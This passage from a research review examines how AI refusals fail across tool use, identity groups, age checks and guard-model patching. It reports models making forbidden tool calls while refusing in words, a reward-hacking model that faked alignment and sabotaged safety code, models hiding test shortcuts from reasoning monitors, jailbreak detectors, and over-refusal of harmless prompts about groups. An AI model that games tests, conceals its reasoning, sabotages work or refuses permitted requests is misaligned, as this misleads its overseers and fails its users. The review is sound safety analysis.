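Some restraint carried over to tool use, since every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in conversation. The difference was small for Qwen, so its refusals in conversation poorly predicted what it would do with tools. Command-R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

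A third version of each request added jailbreak-style framing. This raised Qwen's rate from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35% but did not raise the others, so pressure from the user was not the main cause. Standing instructions that stressed safety reduced Gemma's rate to 3%, compared with 25% under neutral instructions, but Qwen's was still 39%.

The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, so false alarms can't explain the gap. However, some rules look for words such as "evade" or "bypass" in the tool call, so the measurement itself partly depends on surface cues and could miss a harmful call in bland language. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole gap to the tools.

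### Refusing and acting in the same exchange

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested larger commercial models from late 2025 and early 2026. They provided tools with every request and checked whether the model made a forbidden tool call and whether its final message was a refusal. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used jailbreak techniques, so much of the test concerns adversarial shifts.

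Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models avoided them in 21% to 33%. Reminders about privacy and authorisation raised these rates to 95% for Claude and 38% to 73% for the rest.

Sometimes a model refused a request in words but also made a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, and in 211 of them (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. For Claude, the rate was 7%. Even with the safety reminders, the six models together had 219 runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call.

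Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, which came after all the tool calls, so a model could have looked at a record, realised it was confidential, and then declined to pass it on. That is still a failure if looking was forbidden, but it's different from refusing first and acting anyway. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that accessed sensitive data counted as forbidden, whatever its settings. Legitimate requests triggered the rules in 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, so that model's results are less reliable.

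Cartagena and Teixeira attribute much of Claude's advantage to the 74% of neutral runs in which it made no tool calls. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request, so excluding those runs removes many successful refusals. Testing whether a model still uses its tools for legitimate requests would be a better check.

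### Recognising the risk and acting anyway

In a tool task, a model may recognize the harm and continue anyway, as examples from Claude's written reasoning show. A keyword search classed 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases where it acknowledged the risk and then acted, but the search was exploratory, so the exact share is uncertain. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak attempt and resolved not to go along with it, then tried to read four secret credentials because it reasoned that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission".

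Gupta and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside their five models. In four of them, the refusal signal was weaker with tools than in conversation, and in all five, a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its level in conversation prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with.

The models with a restored signal mostly stopped calling tools. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, so it isn't a reliable restraint for a model that has to use tools constantly.

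Changing the setting can also increase both kinds of error. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated more with misuse and refused more harmless requests when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Anthropic reports that its newer Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but this comparison does not include the same requests made in conversation.

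### Safety training that worked only in conversation

In these studies, a person asks for something harmful. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, found a similar split in harmful behaviour that nobody had asked for. Reward hacking means earning a reward by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

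The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat, either in specially written training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code. When asked to work on code for safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time.

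The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like requests. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. As in goal misgeneralization, the training rewarded good behaviour only in conversation, so a model that behaved well only there would earn the same reward as one that behaved well everywhere.

Three remedies were effective against the misbehaviour: making the safety training more varied, preventing the cheating, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third remedy, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

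The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose the tasks, so the 12% figure does not estimate how often ordinary training produces sabotage. The result is more relevant to testing, because a developer who tested this model only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

### How these failures differ from reacting to a word

In all three cases, a restraint that works in familiar conversations weakens in other settings, although the harm is the same. A filter for words like "kill" would not explain any of these cases.

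Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, even though translation removes every English trigger word. A filter based on those words would fail as badly in German as in Yoruba. The model's restraint depends on something that German and English requests share inside the model, and that is weaker or harder to use in Yoruba.

When a model uses tools, the alarming words can remain in the request, and the model may even comment on them, but its output is an action instead of a sentence. A longer list of trigger words would not help if the model flags the danger and makes the tool call anyway.

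The model that learned to cheat is the least like the word filter, because its sabotage began with ordinary coding work, which contained no harmful request to recognise. If its good behaviour depended on a cue, that cue was the conversation.

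## Which people a refusal protects and which users it trusts

A harmful request can also keep the same language and setting while the victim or the user changes. The victim's identity should rarely affect whether a model refuses, but the user's identity sometimes should, since a locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock. However, a model usually has no information about users beyond what they write.

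### Requests that differ only in the group they target

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) measured how much a model's refusals depend on which group a request targets. They took 800 malicious requests from WildGuardMix and left a blank where the name of a group would go. One asked for a blog post arguing that the group did not deserve good education and healthcare. They filled each blank with 41 groups in turn and put the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

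The table shows which targets drew the most and the fewest refusals across the models.

| | Most refusals | Fewest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews | Taoists |
| Sexual orientation | Differed by model | Heterosexual people |

Muslims also ranked near the top in every model, and atheists and Christians near the bottom.

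The models refused many requests regardless of the gender or nationality named. GPT-4o refused 644 of the 800 requests (80.5%) for all five genders, and Llama refused 301 (37.6%). For all 21 nationalities, GPT-4o refused 53.8% and Llama 36.5%. Each remaining request got less than a full refusal for at least one group. Chance explains some of these mixed results, because each request ran only once and the models choose their words partly at random, but chance would not consistently favour the same groups across models.

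The one exception was gender in GPT-4o, whose responses did not differ significantly between the five genders (p = 0.209 in the full table of tests and 0.087 in the main text, against a threshold of 0.05). It refused most of these requests for every gender, which left little room for a difference.

The researchers also tested 24 combined identities, such as Mexican transgender men, on half of the requests. When two well-protected identities were combined, the refusal rate typically fell between their individual rates. If each identity separately triggered refusals, the combined rate should have been higher than either. Combining a well-protected identity with a poorly protected one drew refusals about as often as the well-protected one alone. GPT-4o, however, refused some combinations that included a transgender identity more often than it did for that identity alone.

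Gaps like these give anyone who wants hateful material something to exploit.

### Harmless requests that name a group

Newer models have replaced all three of these, but tests from 2026 still show unequal treatment. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 21 open-weight models and found that the name of a group can also trigger refusals of harmless text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. An older version, Llama-3-8B, declined to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, in case the response seemed discriminatory. Refusals triggered by a group's name can therefore protect the group from hateful requests but also stop its members from talking about themselves.

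Comparing groups in this way is harder than it looks, because test sets contain more hateful text about some groups than others. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group are harmful and 40% of those about another, the overall refusal rates will be 50% and 30%, although the model treats both groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix:

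adjusted refusal rate = P(refusal, given group and harmless) × P(harmless) + P(refusal, given group and harmful) × P(harmful)

In the invented case, with half of all prompts harmful, both groups end up at 35%. In the real data, the correction changed a group's rate by at most 1.16 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model.

Comparisons between groups are still imperfect because the prompts about each group are different sentences, and some may be harsher or more ambiguous than others. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people least, but their most striking figure comes from one small model, Airavata, which gave harmful responses to 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 0.20% of hateful prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims, a fivefold difference between two very small rates.

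### Current models as judges of hate speech

Changing only the group named in a sentence avoids the problem of comparing different sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song tested four current models this way in September 2026. The models classified hate speech, much as a guard model would. The test used 421 sentences from HateCheck, a public test of hate-speech detection, each in seven versions that named women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants.

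On HateCheck as a whole, every model scored above 95% when accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences counted equally. The researchers then compared each group with the other six on the same hateful sentences:

excess missed harm = miss rate for the group − average miss rate for the other six groups

Three models missed more of the hate against women: Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points, DeepSeek Flash by 4.4 and GLM-5.3-Flash by 1.6. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the sentences about women. Hy4 also missed more of the hate against immigrants, by 2.9 points. Other researchers found the same weakness for women in much simpler classifiers in 2021.

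The models gave a reason with each verdict, and these reasons also changed with the group named. Hy4 let through a sentence saying that the speaker can't stand "women like you". Models tended to treat such wording as dislike of one woman, but as an attack on a whole group when it named trans people. Hy4's reasons showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 sentences that it missed for women and caught for other groups. A model's stated reasons don't reliably show what caused its verdict, but here the verdicts changed too. Everyday writing contains many complaints about particular women, so the models may have learned to classify hostility towards women as personal.

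Telling the models what counts as hate speech did not help. Wang and Song gave them HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. One model also became worse at catching hate against immigrants, evidently because the definition does not mention them.

False alarms were spread much more evenly across groups. Most of the apparent differences came from slurs that some groups have reclaimed, which HateCheck includes only for those groups. These differences disappeared when the sentences were identical. Differences in the sentences could also explain part of the gap that Al Hasan and Biswas found in refusals of harmless prompts.

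### Whether some groups need more protection

A developer might defend unequal refusal by arguing that some groups face greater danger. Propaganda against a persecuted minority can contribute to violence, while a hostile article about Canadians probably won't. In the earlier formula, λ would be larger for the minority, because one missed harm would matter as much as a larger number of false refusals.

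A larger λ justifies a lower threshold for refusal when the model is unsure whether a request is harmful, but it doesn't justify answering a plainly malicious request. Every request in Khorramrouz and Levy's test was malicious whichever group it named, so refusing the ones about Canadians too would not have denied anyone a legitimate answer. The greater danger some groups face could be a reason to test their protection first, but it is a poor reason to write propaganda against other groups.

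Protection also doesn't closely match the danger each group faces. Women were among the least protected groups in Khorramrouz and Levy's test, and two of Wang and Song's four classifiers missed clearly more hate against women than against the other groups.

Jokes are a better case for unequal treatment, because who tells a joke about whom can affect how much harm it does. People often object more to "punching down", or mocking those with less power, than to "punching up". Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes in which a person of one identity makes fun of another, and then swapped the two:

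asymmetry = |refusal rate when A jokes about B − refusal rate when B jokes about A|

The study used 80 request templates and 33 identities. The table shows some of the pairs with the largest gaps, in percentage points. In every row, the models refused more often when the person named second joked about the person named first.

| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
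|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Black, White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Female, male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Jewish, atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

Women do get more protection here than men, which shows how much a group's position depends on the task and on the comparison.

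Kim and colleagues argue that refusing jokes by privileged speakers treats identity as evidence of bad intent, while allowing jokes in the other direction treats those speakers as too weak to do harm. Their objection is strongest when both requests have the same obviously hostile purpose. Several templates asked for a joke that attacks someone for being stupid, and GPT-4o could have refused these in both directions. Treating punching up and punching down differently seems defensible for mild jokes, but a 60-point gap looks more like a fixed rule about identities than a judgement about each joke.

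The models also judged the same joke differently depending on who told it to whom. In a second test, one person told another a joke that had nothing to do with identity, and the model classified the speaker's intent as malicious (+1), uncertain (0) or benign (−1). When an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person, the average score was 0.77 higher than in the reverse case for Claude, 0.41 higher for GPT-4o and 0.43 higher for a version of Grok. These gaps were unusually large, as the average over all pairs was between 0.07 and 0.20. Grok's result suggests that a model can refuse almost evenly and yet use identity as a cue to intent, although the researchers used different versions of Grok 4 in the two tests.

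### What a model infers about its user

In Kim and colleagues' test, the person telling the joke was a character. An older paper, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), instead varied what users said about themselves. Each conversation with GPT-3.5 began with a short biography of the user, followed by a sensitive request.

The model refused less often to argue for a political position when the user was likely to share it. It refused 44% of requests to argue for conservative positions when the user was conservative and 76% when the user was liberal. For liberal positions, it refused 68% of requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals. It also tended to treat supporters of an American football team as more conservative when that team's fans are more conservative on average (the correlation was 0.42).

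When users asked for information on illegal or restricted subjects, the model refused women more often than men, young users more often than older ones, and Asian-Americans more often than other ethnic groups. These differences are weaker evidence because ChatGPT wrote the biographies in sets of five, and for these requests even two sets for the same ethnic group could get significantly different refusal rates. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others, so the gaps would be smaller across all sensitive requests.

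Later work suggests that identity matters less than this experiment implied. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models one of 15 identities and a harmless task, such as rating how offensive a text is. The models took on the identity themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about how they treat users.

The task and the model affected refusals more than the identity did. Averaged over models, refusal rates ranged from 1.4% for judging whether one sentence follows from another to 14.7% for rating offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time with an identity and about 75% without one, so most of its refusals did not depend on the identity. Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1% of the time. Newer models did not always refuse less, since Gemma2-9B refused 13.2% of the time and the earlier Gemma-7B refused 0.2%.

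Models refused most often for Black identities (14.7% across models and tasks), followed by White ones (12.3%), and least often for able-bodied ones (4.2%). Mentioning race at all therefore seems to have affected refusals more than which race was mentioned. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of identity, because a different task or model could have produced a very different result.

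Large effects can still appear in individual models. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), language models answered a survey about abortion in the role of 627 women. Llama-3.1-8B failed to answer for 75.0% of the women whose race was given as "Other" and for 8.1% of the White women. No other model in the study refused for any of the women.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small, so they are a poor guide to how the leading chatbots of late 2026 treat different users.

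### Guessing a user's age

Some chatbots now deliberately restrict what they do based on a guess about the user. OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how use changes over time and what age the person gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people discuss.

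These are all cues. A teacher may ask about homework on a weekday afternoon as often as a pupil does, so asking doesn't show that the user is a child.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the version of ChatGPT that users have received since August if the system predicts they are under 18. It limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, material that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The system applies the same protections when it is unsure of a user's age, so OpenAI risks restricting more adults by mistake in order to miss fewer minors.

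Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age-classification system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder cites that figure alongside an estimate of 100 million under-age users a week. If that rate held for all of them, 12 million minors would have got the adult version. The 12% figure comes from early 2026, when OpenAI was planning to let adults generate erotic content, and the system may have improved since.

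There appears to be no published rate for the opposite error, classifying adults as minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults whose accounts had gone into teen mode. If about 100 million of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users are minors, even a 1% error rate would affect at least nine million adults.

Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) found a more basic failure. Outside testers registered accounts as adults and used them repeatedly over many days. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The assessment gives no error rate, and test accounts may not look much like those of real children. Even so, the accounts stayed in adult mode after a direct statement of age, which is better evidence than the time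 of day.

Guessing age from a voice has similar problems. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to audio-capable language models. The models placed the speaker above 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model that gave ages put some children aged 5 to 11 above 18. During the study, a successor replaced one of the models and refused nearly every question about age. A service that relied on the old model would have lost its age check without changing anything itself.

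### What users can do about a mistake

An adult in ChatGPT's teen mode can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says on its help page that Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. After someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. But verification isn't available for every account, and some adults will not want to send a company a photo of their face.

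The remedy also corrects only one of the two errors. Adults in teen mode have a reason to complain, while a 14-year-old with the adult version has little reason to report it. Complaints can therefore make a system look too strict even if it misses many children. To measure both errors, OpenAI would need to test the system on people whose ages are known.

Anthropic may ban people under 18 from Claude. If an identity check fails, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* advises users to try again with better lighting or another document, then contact the company. The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that a check can involve a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a scan of facial geometry. Anthropic said the checks applied only to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned.

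Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. We can't infer from this what share of all bans were wrong, because many banned people never appeal and those who do are more likely to have a good case.

Wrongly suspending an account can do more damage than wrongly refusing a request, which denies the user one answer. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards wrongly suspended over 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). The suspensions cut staff off from data and routine work.

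### Claims that anyone can make

Users can also say that they belong to a group that deserves more trust, such as doctors or security researchers. This is useful evidence only if genuine members say it more often than impostors:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim, given genuine) / P(claim, given impostor)

Suppose nine out of ten people who ask a certain security question are professionals and the rest are attackers, so the odds that someone asking is a professional are 9 to 1. If 60% of the professionals mention their job and 10% of the attackers falsely claim to be professionals, the odds for a user who makes the claim are 54 to 1. But once attackers learn that the claim works, they will all make it. The odds then fall to 5.4 to 1, and a user who claims to be a professional is slightly less likely to be one than the average person asking.

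Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the operators of an espionage campaign had posed as staff of a legitimate security firm when they used Claude.

Believing a false claim and acting on it are different failures. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), researchers told several chatbots that the user was their developer. They examined separately whether a model accepted the claim and whether accepting it changed what the model allowed the user to do. A false claim is more dangerous when the model itself decides how much help to give, because no separate system has to agree before the claim can have an effect.

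### What verification changes

A developer can instead check credentials outside the conversation and tie them to an account. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it kept Mythos 5 for trusted partners. In November, it offered Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and let organisations that work in those fields apply for Mythos 5.2, which runs on the same underlying model.

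When a developer verifies its customers, a dishonest user can no longer open an account just by claiming to work for an approved organisation. The developer can also trace misuse to a known customer, hold that customer responsible and withdraw access.

Verification also produces errors. Suppose again that 900 professionals and 100 attackers want help with a security task, and that all the attackers will claim to be professionals if it helps. An approval process accepts 540 of the professionals and leaves out the other 360. It also accepts three attackers who work for approved organisations.

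| Rule | Missed harm | False restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone who claims to be a professional | 100% | 0% |
| Help only people with verified access | 3% | 40% |
| Help nobody | 0% | 100% |

By the earlier formula, verified access is the best of the three options if one missed harm matters as much as roughly 4 to 180 false refusals. Below that range, the developer should help everyone, and above it, the developer should help nobody. The numbers are invented, but the range shows why verification suits requests that are both dangerous and useful to many people. It is a poor choice for ordinary questions, where nobody should need a credential, and for help so dangerous that even three attackers getting it would be too many.

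Verification cannot stop those three attackers, because their credentials are genuine and a credential shows where someone works rather than what they intend to do. An employee may have a grudge, or an outsider may take over an approved account. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes several levels of access, from basic registration to full identity checks like those banks carry out, and accepts that this "would not eliminate dual-use risks". Models with verified users therefore still need some restraint that depends on the request.

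The 360 professionals without access did nothing wrong. They might be students, freelancers or staff of small organisations that never applied. Offering several levels of access can reduce the harm to them if people without full approval still get most of what they need. Partial answers, another option in the same framework, would give a user some help while leaving out the riskiest details.

A boundary can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to how they would use a model. In June 2026, days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. Keegan reports that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

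## What patches fix, and training aimed at the harm itself

Developers usually respond to a failed restraint with a narrow patch. They collect examples of the failure and add them to the training data or to a filter. Suppose the chatbot that refuses every request containing "kill" answers questions about poisoning a neighbour. Its developer can add "poison" to its list of blocked words. The chatbot then refuses those questions, but it still answers ones that describe the poison without using the word, and it stops helping people who have touched poison ivy.

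Most real patches consist of training examples instead of single words, so they can cover more than the failure that prompted them.

### Patching after a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a patch blocks an attack when developers have seen very little of it. They took six known ways of disguising harmful requests and gave the defenders one successful example of each. They then used a language model to try to generate 1,000 variants for each disguise, in the same style but with other harmful aims, and fine-tuned a guard model on these variants and on everyday requests.

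Averaged over three protected models, attack success fell by 99.6% on new requests with the same six disguises and by 93.6% on altered versions of those disguises that the guard had not seen. Without the generated variants, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when the guard had all of them.

Another repair had a language model write text patterns to match the observed attacks. Patterns written from one example of each disguise cut successful attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the fine-tuned guard did.

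The test probably overstates how well both repairs work. All the harmful requests came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, so some test requests may closely resemble training ones. The harmless requests in both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, filtered to remove inappropriate content. The fine-tuned guard led to only slightly more refusals of these requests, but few of them are likely to sound dangerous. The test is therefore little help in judging whether the guard would wrongly refuse someone who asks how to kill a Python process. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to WildChat.

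### Detectors that go out of date

The researchers in that study made the altered disguises themselves. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) instead used jailbreaks that people had shared online between February and December 2023. Their dated collection has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

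Retraining the detector every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, largely solved the problem. With false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining lowered the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. That was about as good as having people label all the earlier requests every week.

This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled older ones. The detector recognised enough of each week's versions to learn from them, which prepared it for the next week's. The method fails on a completely new kind of attack, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake.

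Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it, so their figures measure how quickly a detector loses effectiveness when nobody is trying to evade it. The rate also depends partly on how they collected the jailbreaks, many of which they sampled in proportion to users' votes on a website.

### Six patches in a row

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial guard model, sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor, since April 2026. When the guard lets a new threat through, staff confirm the failure and supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system keeps 50–70% of the 4,000 and trains a new guard on all the data collected so far.

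A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the company's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. The table shows F1 scores for six threats in the order the company patched them.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own patch | Just after its own patch | After all six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
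| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Every patch fixed its own threat, and later patches did not undo the fix. The patches also helped on versions of the three disguises that other researchers had published and the guard had not trained on. Scores on those versions rose from 75–89 just before the relevant patch to 92–98 just after. But patches for other threats raised a threat's score by only 3 to 11 points.

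The table probably makes patches look narrower than they are. A threat started a new round only if the current guard let it through, so the table leaves out any threat that earlier patches had already covered. The figures show that gaps remained after each patch, but not what share of new threats a patch covers.

A developer also has to notice a failure before patching it. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when it detects unusual input. Misinformation about territory reads like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never detected it as unusual and scored 18.8. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun seldom asked for help when it passed the coin. Sangfor's system also measures how far a request's meaning lies from the training examples, and staff review any cluster of at least 30 distant requests.

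The system closed 14 of 15 new threats in its first two months. It failed twice on attacks in a low-resource language, and staff had to take over. The models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, so patches are harder to make where refusal is often already weakest. These results come from a company testing its own product, and they cover only short exchanges.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

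The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that some patches will fail no matter how many a developer adds. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains the argument with an AI system that aims to make people happy. The system considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and after the programmers ban a longer list of drugs, it considers inventing a new one. When they ban it from giving people any drug, it considers paying humans to give them drugs instead.

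If an agent chooses the option with the highest value U, and its programmers subtract a penalty P from the options they recognise as bad, it will then choose the option with the highest U − P. Suppose giving people heroin has a value of 100, a slightly different scheme has a value of 99, and the best harmless option has a value of 60. A penalty on heroin moves the agent to the scheme worth 99. Options similar to the penalised one usually have high values for the same reasons, so the agent's next choice tends to be a close variant that the penalty doesn't cover.

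Arbital lists three preconditions for patches to fail. The system must search for options that serve its original aim, the world must offer too many similar options for anyone to list them all, and the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because a designer can check every other square. A chess program needs no patches to identify a win, because the rules define one exactly.

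Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that an agent built to maximise a stated goal, with penalties for known bad solutions, "looks totally doomed" for many reasons. He expected sensible developers to build something else. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced agents would end up maximising something anyway. The more useful question here is whether the systems that developers actually patch search for solutions at all.

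A guard model only scores requests, and it has no goal that a patch could block. If the requests change only through natural shifts, a patch removes some errors and leaves the others unchanged. The results of Piet and colleagues fit this, because detection kept up with attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

People who want harmful answers do search. Suppose a guard misses 5% of the ways to word a certain harmful request, and a patch reduces this to 0.5%. For people who pick a wording at random and ask once, the patch prevents nine tenths of the missed harm. Someone who keeps trying new wordings needs about 20 attempts on average before the patch and about 200 after it. The patch costs this person time but doesn't stop them, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account. (The numbers are invented and assume that each attempt is independent of the others.)

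Real attackers can do better than random attempts by revising requests that fail, as GPT-5.1 did for Golchin and Wetter. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard trained against an attacker that kept changing its methods. As training continued, the success rate of attack types left out of training fell from 54% to 26%, so the guard's defenses partly generalized beyond the attacks it had trained on.

Arbital recommends limiting an AI system to kinds of action its designers have approved, instead of banning known bad ones. This leaves a much smaller space in which to search for gaps. But it also blocks many harmless actions that nobody has thought to approve, much as Anthropic's first biology safeguards for Fable 5 blocked most ordinary biology questions. Verified access lets fewer people search for gaps but doesn't reduce how many there are.

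### A penalty that made shortcuts quieter

Training is also a search, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns more reward. If a penalty depends on a cue for bad behaviour, training can remove the cue without removing the behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a case where this happened by accident. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem, also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. The model could therefore lower the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts.

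Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

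The number of openly discussed shortcuts may have fallen by much less than the 61% fall in related terms. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase applies to their number, it would have taken 126 at the end. Openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept talking about shortcuts roughly as much as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the earlier run to stop talking about them. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, because models can get better at finding them during any long training run.

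Solutions that came with an open admission received less reward than the same solutions without one, so training favoured leaving the admission out. This could happen without the model planning to hide anything. Yudkowsky's argument applies here even though the search took place in the training procedure rather than in the model's own deliberation.

Such pressure can help when it is light. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that lightly training against a monitor of the model's reasoning, by including it in the reward, can produce more capable and better-behaved agents. But developers may apply this pressure without noticing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. It warns that misleading reasoning can make intentional misbehaviour look like a mistake, and that later models could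 inherit this kind of reasoning if they start from the reasoning of earlier ones. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on models' reasoning in its risk report.

### Reasoning from a written policy

A broader repair is to train a model to work out which rule applies before it answers. OpenAI researchers introduced this in 2024 as deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) sets out how developers make the training data:

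1. A strong reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant parts of a written safety policy.
2. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, followed by an answer.
3. The developers remove the policy from the example, leaving the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Another model scores the examples, and the developers discard the poor ones.
5. The model in training learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.

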